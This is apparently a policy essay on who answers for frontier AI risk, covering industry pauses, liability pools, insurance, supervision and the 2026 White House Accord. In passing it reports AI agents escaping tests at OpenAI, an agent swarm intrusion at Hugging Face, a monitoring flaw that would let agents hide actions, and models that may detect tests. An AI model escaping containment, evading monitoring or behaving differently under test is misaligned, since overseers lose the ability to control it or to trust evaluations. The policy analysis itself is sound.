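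So a leading company can stop for some weeks without losing its place, but we can infer much less from the events of 2026 about a year-long pause. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which makes up for part of the delay. OpenAI paused after its own models escaped, and a company has to repair failed containment whether or not anyone is racing. OpenAI was therefore dealing with a risk it already owned. Its pauses did not slow Google's work, and nobody has shown that Google either hurried or hesitated because of them.

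OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

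### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September, between the two companies' slowdowns, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), links to a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the intrusion at Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

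He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Supervisors already work inside banks this way in some countries. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

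The steps address the incentives in the payoff table. Evaluators can tell each company sooner whether a rival is cheating, but they don't impose a penalty by themselves. An agreed limit with a penalty would remove the gain from going fast.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Altman also warned against concentrating power over AI in a few organisations and did not think pacing would end innovation. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The case for a common rule is that some companies may not delay a model voluntarily when they have such concerns.

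President Trump refused. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the United States dominant. That reading had some basis, because Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment at the same time, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

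By the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was asking for laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of development. He still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

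The proposed speed limit shows how far Anthropic thinks it can go alone. The company has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models, with an exception for safety work. It wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer. Part of that difference may be caution about an untried rule, since Anthropic presents its own measures as experiments, but part is probably due to competition. A legislator could ask every developer how long it would wait by itself and how long it would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

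Embedded evaluators have made the most progress. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz praises the commitment but thinks the reality falls short of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect, so full access is costly and awkward. Evaluators can't tell whether a company is cheating with a new training method if they aren't allowed to see it.

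### Self-interest and antitrust law

Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, welcomes a slowdown but distrusts the people proposing it. She thinks Amodei's plan may be an attempt to head off government regulation as pressure for it grows. She asks who would choose the evaluators, and whether an industry body should make decisions that affect everybody. Her suspicion was stronger in September, because Amodei has since asked for binding federal rules that would let states go further and would not shield companies from lawsuits.

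A law can serve a company's interests too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this criticism in November, according to Freedom Bunker. He fears that large developers with many lawyers would write the rules to shut out newcomers, and that nobody would control the officials with power over AI. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which partly answers the worry about small firms but doesn't help a newcomer that reaches the frontier. Others think Amodei asks for too little. Casar, the congressman who questioned Anthropic about its test incidents, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

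Ramos also asks whether American antitrust law would allow the companies to agree on a slower pace. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. If five developers promised one another not to train larger models for six months, a court might well see that as limiting output.

A safety motive might not make an agreement to limit competition legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and held that if competition was dangerous in some industry, Congress would have to make the exception.

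Judges have reason to be wary of companies coordinating on safety, because the companies could also agree to be careless. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Antitrust law still lets each company pause by itself, admit evaluators and publish its safety methods, and competitors can usually develop technical standards together through an open process. Agreeing on a binding speed limit is much riskier without help from the state, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need it. If Congress set the limit, the companies would not have to agree on one. According to Punto Informatico, a law has better prospects in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, although Trump could veto it.

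### Whether companies answer for a race they entered

It is too convenient for a company to join a race and then blame the race. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to build frontier models. Amodei concedes, as Anthropic's Risk Reports had earlier, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The companies partly create the payoffs in the table themselves, since a developer that boasts of its lead or undercuts a rival's prices makes it harder for others to go slow.

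Courts have sometimes held racers liable for harm that another racer caused. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two drivers raced on a public road in Delaware, and one hit an oncoming car. The court held both liable, including the driver who hit no one, because the race itself was negligent. A claimant might try the same argument against AI developers, but the case would be much harder because building AI is lawful, developers have not agreed to race, and faster development brings some benefits that people want.

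The payoff table also ranks racing together (1 point) above being left behind (0 points), an assumption that a company should have to defend. If racing together were worth −1, a firm that expected its rival to go fast would do better to go slow. A developer that warns of catastrophe and races anyway must therefore believe either that catastrophe is unlikely or that its own presence makes it less likely. Amodei holds the second view, saying that Anthropic's example raises standards at other companies because job candidates, customers and journalists start asking them for the same practices. This is plausible but hard to test.

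Each developer is responsible for entering the race, for the speed it chooses, and for what it tells the public and legislators about the need for speed. A regulator can demand an explanation for all of these. But one developer can't be expected to stop the race, because the others would continue, so no one is responsible for the overall pace until some authority can bind all the companies at once.

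### Theft and misuse by states

The authority that could bind the companies is usually a state, and states compete with each other too. They can also steal models, use them against other countries, or fail to stop companies on their territory from doing harm abroad.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) considers what a developer would need to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. Such an attack could involve up to a thousand experts, a budget of up to $1 billion, and years of work, supported by infrastructure that a state had built over decades. RAND concluded that a company would need help from its own government's security services to withstand one. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News, and its staff have fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These are good measures against criminals and many state hackers, and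 the company would be at fault if it lacked them. But beyond a certain point, the company lacks the capacity that a risk owner needs. Its government has more of that capacity but usually has no duty to use it for a private firm.

A foreign intelligence service needs to steal only one of several comparable models, just as the attacker could use any of five weakly guarded ones. The most careful company can therefore spend heavily on security and barely reduce the chance that a model is stolen somewhere in the industry.

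A state that uses AI for an attack can deny it. In the Claude Code case mentioned earlier, Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group based on its own investigation. A developer can close the accounts and warn the targets, so it owns part of the risk, but it can't question a foreign ministry.

Little may follow from a cyberattack even when governments agree on who was behind it. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House later estimated at about $10 billion. The United States, Britain and others blamed the Russian military. Russia denied it and has paid none of the victims. American prosecutors later charged six Russian intelligence officers but could not arrest them.

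### What international law would require

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop and make full reparation. The acts of its army or intelligence service count as its own. The acts of private hackers or companies generally count only when the state directed or controlled the operation. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the Contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for every abuse they committed, because it had not controlled the operations involved. A government that quietly tolerates a group of hackers is even harder to connect to their attacks.

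A company that can prove who stole its model might still have no clear international rule to invoke. International law has no general ban on spying in peacetime, and lawyers disagree about when copying data from a foreign computer violates another state's sovereignty. The case would be stronger if the stolen model were later used to shut down hospitals and investigators could show which state had used it.

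Accidents raise a different question, because the company that causes them is usually private. Suppose an American developer's agents escape from a test and disable a hospital in Germany. The United States did not do this, but it may have breached its duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal made Canada pay for the damage that fumes from a private smelter did to farmland across the border. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known of mines in its waters and had not warned the British ships that struck them.

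A state can exercise due diligence and still fail to prevent harm, so much would depend on what the US government knew beforehand. After 2026 it could hardly claim that such an accident was unforeseeable. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Germany could argue that by then a reasonable government would have required safety assessments and prompt warnings to other countries.

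The United States would have several replies. The Commission's separate rules on preventing cross-border harm, also from 2001, call for prior authorisation, risk assessment and notification, but they cover only harm through physical consequences. It is arguable whether that includes a hospital whose computers stop working. States also disagree about whether due diligence is binding law in cyberspace. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts listed a version of it among norms it called voluntary. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care by a state overseeing an AI company.

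Germany would also need somewhere to bring its claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China has accepted its jurisdiction over disputes in general. Here the ownership test fails mainly at the fourth question, because no institution can make the state explain itself and pay. A state can still protest, impose sanctions or take limited countermeasures, but these work better against a weak country than against the two that lead in AI. The gradual harms described earlier are even harder to bring a claim over, because the companies that contribute to them operate in several countries and no state could identify when another failed in its duty.

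### What governments have begun to do

After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. In a note to his November essay, Amodei still described the measure as a step towards establishing a hotline.

A hotline would be most useful when an accident crosses a border. If an escaped agent attacked a Chinese network, an American official could explain at once that nobody had ordered the attack, which might prevent retaliation. The announced arrangement can make the consequences of the race less dangerous, but it doesn't oblige either government to pay for damage, admit inspectors or slow its companies down.

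The UN Security Council held a briefing on AI two days before the announcement. According to a critical commentary in IPS Journal, Altman and Amodei spoke, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry and the member governments. The Council's mandate is peace and security, so the briefing left out work and inequality. According to the commentary, the Council unfortunately did not consider a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

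The UN Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, which no other UN body can do in matters of peace and security. But the United States and China can each veto them, so the Council is unlikely to impose a speed limit on AI development that either opposes.

Countries without frontier developers have to live with the results of this competition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a working paper with data up to 30 July, examines the rules themselves in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough of a market or enough regional influence to affect how companies deploy models, and it counts the European Union as one jurisdiction.

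Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the study had rules or guidance in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were binding law. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as they covered a system's capabilities, so officials usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system before they can act. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

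Some analysts think middle powers should stop trying to regulate American AI developers. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that foreign rules cannot restrain these developers while the US government treats control over AI as a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how their own hospitals, banks and ministries use the models. Schwab and colleagues also cite the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full safety documents only where the law requires them. European data-protection rules spread more easily because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply and then had little reason to keep a second version.

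If a rule for the most dangerous models requires a change to the model itself, applying the safeguard everywhere may cost a company less than making a separate version for each market. That gives a country with a large market some influence over a company it cannot license, though much less over two governments that are racing each other. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study. Whether a developer would change a model for them or stop offering it there depends on how much business it would lose and how many other countries asked for the same change.

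## How to give an unowned risk an owner

Nuclear operators, insurers, airlines and banks have all created risks that no single company could control or pay for. Governments and these industries built institutions to deal with the risks, and some of those institutions have lasted for decades. Which institution is worth copying for AI depends on where the ownership test fails.

| What is missing | Instrument | Where others have used it | How it can fail |
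|---|---|---|---|
| Money to pay for the harm | Pooled liability | Nuclear power, insurance | The pool is too small, or its members don't watch one another |
| A safeguard that one company can afford alone | A rule that binds every competitor | Car exhaust | Companies cheat in tests |
| A single cause | A supervisor for the whole market | Banking since 2008 | The supervisor sees a danger and can't act |
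| Evidence, or a body that can demand it | Incident reports and an investigation board | Aviation | Companies hide incidents, or ministers dismiss the investigators |
| A clear duty of care | Standards and licensed private auditors | Stockbroking | Auditors try to please the companies that pay them |

Car exhaust is the simplest case. In the 1960s, an American carmaker that added an expensive device to clean its cars' exhaust would have lost buyers to rivals that did not. In 1970 Congress required all carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90%, and most 1975 models had catalytic converters. But such rules depend on reliable tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Regulators will have the same difficulty with an AI model that can detect a test.

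### A bill that one company cannot pay

Suppose a company's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $500 million a year, but the company can pay only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A safety measure that costs $150 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would save society $250 million a year but the company only $50 million, so a company that looks only at its own costs won't buy it.

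Stricter liability doesn't solve this, because victims still couldn't collect $500 billion from a company that has $100 billion. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has drafted a model state bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as the law already does for blasting. It would help victims who can't prove carelessness because the evidence is inside the company. The group's other bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), provides for joint and several liability, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any liable company in the supply chain that had enough money.

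*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes instead that if a frontier developer caused a disaster and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman models this on American state insurance guaranty associations. When an insurer becomes insolvent, these associations pay its customers' claims up to a limit and collect the money from the surviving insurers, usually in proportion to the premiums they earn in the state.

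In the example, suppose four rivals share the remaining $400 billion equally. Each then has an expected bill of $100 million a year for a disaster caused by another company, and the safety measure would cut that to $50 million. The measure costs $150 million and would reduce the five companies' combined expected bill by $250 million a year. If each contributed $30 million, each would be $20 million better off.

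The pool leaves the responsible company's own saving at $50 million, so it works only if the rivals help pay for the measure or press the company to adopt it. Each rival would prefer the others to do this. If one of the five companies refuses to contribute, the other four can pay $37.5 million each and still gain. If two refuse, the remaining three have to pay $50 million each, which is exactly what they save, so they have no reason to contribute. The pool therefore replaces a shortage of money with a collective action problem, although five companies can probably solve it more easily than a whole society can.

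Friedman would set each company's share according to how risky the company is, using a formula based on computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they reflect a company's size more than how careful it is. A developer that halved its risk through better monitoring would owe the same share as before. The formula could include safeguards, but then someone would have to inspect them.

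Pooling might also make companies careless, because others would pay for part of their mistakes. Friedman's main answer is for the pool to pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own money. But that could destroy a company that was about to make a safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and models to a less scrupulous buyer. He therefore considers letting the pool pay earlier, perhaps as a loan. However, if the rivals started paying after the first $50 billion, the company would save only $25 million a year from the safety measure, and its incentive to adopt the measure would depend even more on pressure from its rivals.

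The record of the guaranty associations is discouraging on that point. In *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997), Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found that shareholder-owned insurers made riskier investments after states introduced the funds. If competitors had watched one another closely, those investments should have become less risky.

### The nuclear industry's pool

American nuclear operators have their own pool under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owners of a plant buy $500 million of private insurance for harm outside the site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 95 reactors, which makes a pool of about $15 billion.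 The operators would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year in total, so victims might wait more than six years for all of the money. Congress would decide what to do about any damage that the insurance and the pool didn't cover.

No accident has exhausted the first $500 million, so nobody knows how well the pool would work. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the most serious at an American commercial reactor, cost insurers about $71 million. The insurance and the pool together would cover about 3% of the $500 billion disaster in the example.

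Congress also capped the nuclear industry's liability to encourage private investment in nuclear power, whereas Friedman wants a pool that makes AI companies bear more of the cost they create. A legislature that copied the nuclear cap along with the pool could subsidise the risk. Caps are also hard to remove once an industry relies on them. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) reports that Congress extended the act from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065.

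Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979. Its teams include staff from other companies and grade every plant. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the institute, takes its title from the operators' belief that another accident anywhere could close them all. Congress had made operators share the cost of an accident in 1975, but they created the institute only after Three Mile Island, so fear of losing public permission to operate seems to have influenced them more than the shared cost did. Most of them were also regional monopolies and lost little by showing one another their methods, whereas AI developers would lose much more.

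### Collusion, newcomers and foreign companies

A pool would give each developer a legitimate reason to inspect its rivals and to want them to slow down. An outsider could hardly tell such a pool apart from a cartel. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements after weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but he suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to remove the doubt.

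*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying AI subscribers sued the companies on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's call to pace development, and that a slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Publicly endorsing the same essay may not count as an agreement in the legal sense, but members of a pool would be much more exposed to such a claim because they would meet regularly and have money at stake. A narrow exemption could let them share test results and set minimum safeguards with an official present, while keeping prices and release dates off the agenda.

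Newcomers are a harder problem, because an equal share of $400 billion would bankrupt almost any start-up, and even a company with 1% of the total weight in Friedman's formula would owe $4 billion. But exempting small companies would also exempt a careless one that had built a dangerous model cheaply. A fixed yearly premium for small members would be fairer, as long as every company whose models pass a certain level of capability has to join.

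The established members might also write safety standards that only they can meet. Smaller developers already suspect the US government of something similar. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described their complaints in August, while the largest companies were meeting officials at the White House to discuss how the government would regulate frontier models.

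A foreign developer may have no assets that a local court can seize. A state could require developers to join the pool before selling there, but this wouldn't stop people from downloading an open-weight model. Legislators would have to decide whether the pool covers disasters caused by developers who haven't joined. Covering them would make members pay for companies they can't inspect, but excluding them might leave victims with nothing.

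Oil shipping has a partial solution. When a tanker's owner and insurer can't pay for a spill, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds can pay the victims, wherever the ship came from. The Funds collect their money from companies that receive oil by sea in the member states. An AI fund could likewise charge the cloud companies and large deployers that bring foreign models into a country, which would give them a reason to avoid developers that refuse inspection.

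Friedman also concedes that his pool needs effective liability law. It starts to pay only after a court has found a company liable. It can therefore cover a shortfall of money, but it does nothing about the slow loss of public trust, because no court could identify a company liable for that.

### Making companies pay for near misses

A company that causes a small accident normally pays only for the harm that accident did. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should add punitive damages when the conduct that caused the accident also risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. The company would then pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe happens, while it still exists and has money.

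In the example, the company can't pay $400 billion of the disaster's damages, which is an expected loss of $400 million a year. Suppose the same carelessness also leads to small accidents, with a yearly chance of 1 in 50. To make the company bear the missing $400 million, courts would have to add $20 billion in punitive damages for each small accident. If the safety measure halves the chance of both kinds of accident, the company saves $200 million a year in expected punitive damages as well as the original $50 million. Its total saving of $250 million equals society's, so it has a reason to spend the $150 million without help from its rivals.

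The intrusion at Hugging Face looks like a suitable case, because the reported damage was modest but hundreds of agents took part.

The proposal's weakness is that a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right addition is $2 billion instead of $20 billion, and AI experts disagree by far more than a factor of ten. The US Supreme Court has also held, in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the small accident did $100 million of damage, nine times that sum would be $900 million, less than a twentieth of the $20 billion. Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness, a condition Weil wants to drop.

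Some disasters also happen without smaller accidents first. A terrorist group that uses a model to make a pathogen might cause no minor accident along the way. And if near misses are very rare, the company couldn't pay the amount required for each one. With a yearly chance of 1 in 500, it would have to pay $200 billion per near miss, twice what it has.

### What insurers can add

A liability insurer promises to pay the damages a company owes, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous the company is. It can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured, long before most American states had inspectors.

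Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI*, argue that insurance cannot replace liability. They are responding to a draft report by experts advising California, which suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. They are right that the two go together, because a company has little reason to insure itself against damages that no court will make it pay.

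Insurance also has an upper limit. An insurer that covers the company for $100 billion would save $50 million a year from the safety measure, the same as the company would, so it would not insist that the company spend $150 million on it. The company could not buy cover for the full $500 billion, because all the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital in total in 2024.

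AI losses may also be hard to spread. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they rarely burn down on the same day, but one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance is therefore most promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from a chatbot that gives a bank's customers wrong advice.

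### Supervising the whole market

Pools, punitive damages and insurance all depend on a company that a court can find liable. For harm that many companies cause together, the nearest precedent is the change in financial supervision after 2008. Before the crisis, supervisors mainly asked whether each bank could survive its own losses. A bank in difficulty could plan to sell some of its investments, which looked prudent. But when many banks sold similar investments at once, prices collapsed, which weakened all of them.

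Governments then created bodies to watch the system as a whole, such as the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States. These bodies look for investments that many firms hold, chains of lending, and companies whose failure would bring down others. In an exercise that the Bank of England completed in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to the same market shock. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them. A supervisor who examined only one fund would have missed this mismatch, because the fund's plan looked reasonable on its own.

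Such bodies are useful only if they can act. In March 2020 the British committee cut an extra capital requirement for all banks to zero so they could keep lending during the pandemic. The American council was less successful with large companies outside banking. It selected four for stricter supervision, but a court overturned one of those decisions in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three.

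An AI counterpart could start by measuring:

- how many hospitals, banks and public offices depend on each model, and how fast they could switch to another;
- how often the leading models make the same mistakes;
- where competing sellers use the same pricing agent;
- which testing firms and cloud companies several developers share;
- how well guarded the weakest of the most capable models is, since an attacker will choose that one;
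- how quickly capabilities are improving, and how much of the research AI systems do.

The supervisor could then copy the Bank of England's exercise. Suppose three models serve 60%, 25% and 15% of a country's hospitals, and every hospital that uses the first plans to switch to the second in an emergency. Each hospital's plan looks sound on its own. But if the first model fails and the second provider has room for only a fifth more customers, it can take on just 5% of the country's hospitals, and the other 55% would have no working system. The supervisor could require spare capacity, different backups or staged updates, which no single hospital can arrange for the whole country.

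The comparison with banking has limits. Financial supervisors can express most dangers in money and require banks to hold more capital, while AI has no common unit that covers shared errors, hacking and lost jobs. An AI supervisor might concentrate on dependence, which it can count, and neglect public trust, which it can barely measure. It would also be tempted not to intervene during a boom. Still, it would have a duty that nobody has at present, to look for combined effects, and a legislature could question it if it missed them.

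### Reports and investigations

A supervisor would need to know about near misses as well as accidents. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976, and it removes the names before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

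A similar system could have helped the developers that used Irregular. If the first person to notice something odd in its tests had been able to report it safely to a central body, that body could have warned all the developers at once.

Forgiving people who report near misses conflicts with Weil's plan to punish near misses heavily. Suppose a company would owe $20 billion if it reported a near miss, and has an even chance of hiding it. It will report only if the penalty for being caught hiding it is more than $40 billion. A legislature could combine the two ideas by greatly reducing the damages for companies that report promptly. It could also protect employees completely while their employer stays liable.

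A regulator learns from reports that something happened, but somebody then has to find out why. Kierans and colleagues point out that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes it hard to establish liability for AI harm. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently of the regulator. It can subpoena records, but it can't fine anybody or make rules. Litigants can't use its conclusions about the cause of an accident in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. A board with these powers could have examined why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue, a question that METR's remit excluded.

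The United States has tried a weaker version for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 and published a harsh report on Microsoft in 2024, after Chinese hackers read American officials' email. But it could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone networks. An AI board would need fixed terms, its own budget and the legal power to compel evidence.

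### Private auditors with legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies check developers before any damage occurs, whereas investigators usually arrive afterwards. The government would license and oversee these bodies, and certification would be voluntary. Certified developers would receive protection from liability when customers misused their models. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a discussion of the proposal, describes a marketplace of such bodies, each with its own standards. Ball has cited FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight, as a successful example.

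Private bodies can pay engineers more than most governments can, and can change their standards faster than a legislature can change a law. The protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to take part, but it also removes a reason to be careful. In the $500 billion example, if the disaster involves misuse by a customer, a protected company no longer saves even $50 million from the safety measure, so it will spend the $150 million only if the certifier requires it to. The protection would also stop Friedman's pool from working in such cases, because a company that owes nothing can't exhaust its ability to pay.

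The certifiers may be lenient, too. Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess mortgage investments and could hire a different agency if they disliked the result. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many investments that later collapsed. Developers that could choose among competing certifiers would have the same influence over them. A regulator could reduce that influence by assigning a certifier to each developer.

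California's SB 813 began with a similar bargain. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the original proposal gave certified developers a defence against certain civil claims. A later draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature removed that presumption, so an audit is now only one relevant fact in a lawsuit.

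The enacted law partly addresses the rating agencies' problem. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state-approved auditor may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The state can suspend an auditor or withdraw its approval. The BSA objected that methods for assessing AI were not mature enough for the state to endorse, and that the bill did too little to ensure that auditors are competent. The first objection is a good reason to avoid the strong legal protection in the earlier drafts, but a weaker reason to have no auditors, since methods are unlikely to mature if nobody uses them.

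The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related problem in an OpenAI blueprint for federal regulation. Some of the most important duties the blueprint lists, including outside audits and comparable safety reports, can't work until other steps are complete. For example, an auditor first needs an agreed standard and a way to measure whether a company meets it.

### The White House Accord

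On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent outside auditor, and appoints an independent committee of its board to oversee the other three layers.

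The accord fills one page and is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common auditor or require a single testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who look for different things. The promises might gain some legal force indirectly, because if a company falsely told customers that it complied, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

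CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards are due, which is the sequencing problem the Institute for Security and Technology described. Because the standards are internal, a company could also pass its audit by setting them low.

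Even if all six companies keep every promise, the accord will mainly address risks that already have owners. Under the accord, each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It requires no one to study how the companies' systems affect one another and sets no limit on the pace of development. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to discuss shared risks, though Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

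The administration has a separate group, the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February. According to Baker Botts, it will also consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. One of its leaders is FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

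### How to check whether an assignment worked

A legislature can announce that somebody now answers for a risk without changing anything in practice. Five questions help to tell the difference:

1. Is there a named body with the job? "The industry" and "all stakeholders" do not count, because nobody can summon them.
2. Can that body obtain information that a company would rather keep to itself?
3. Can it act on what it learns, for example by stopping a test, ordering a repair or imposing a fine?
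4. Is there enough money for its staff and, where people may be hurt, for compensation?
5. On what date will somebody else check whether the risk has fallen?

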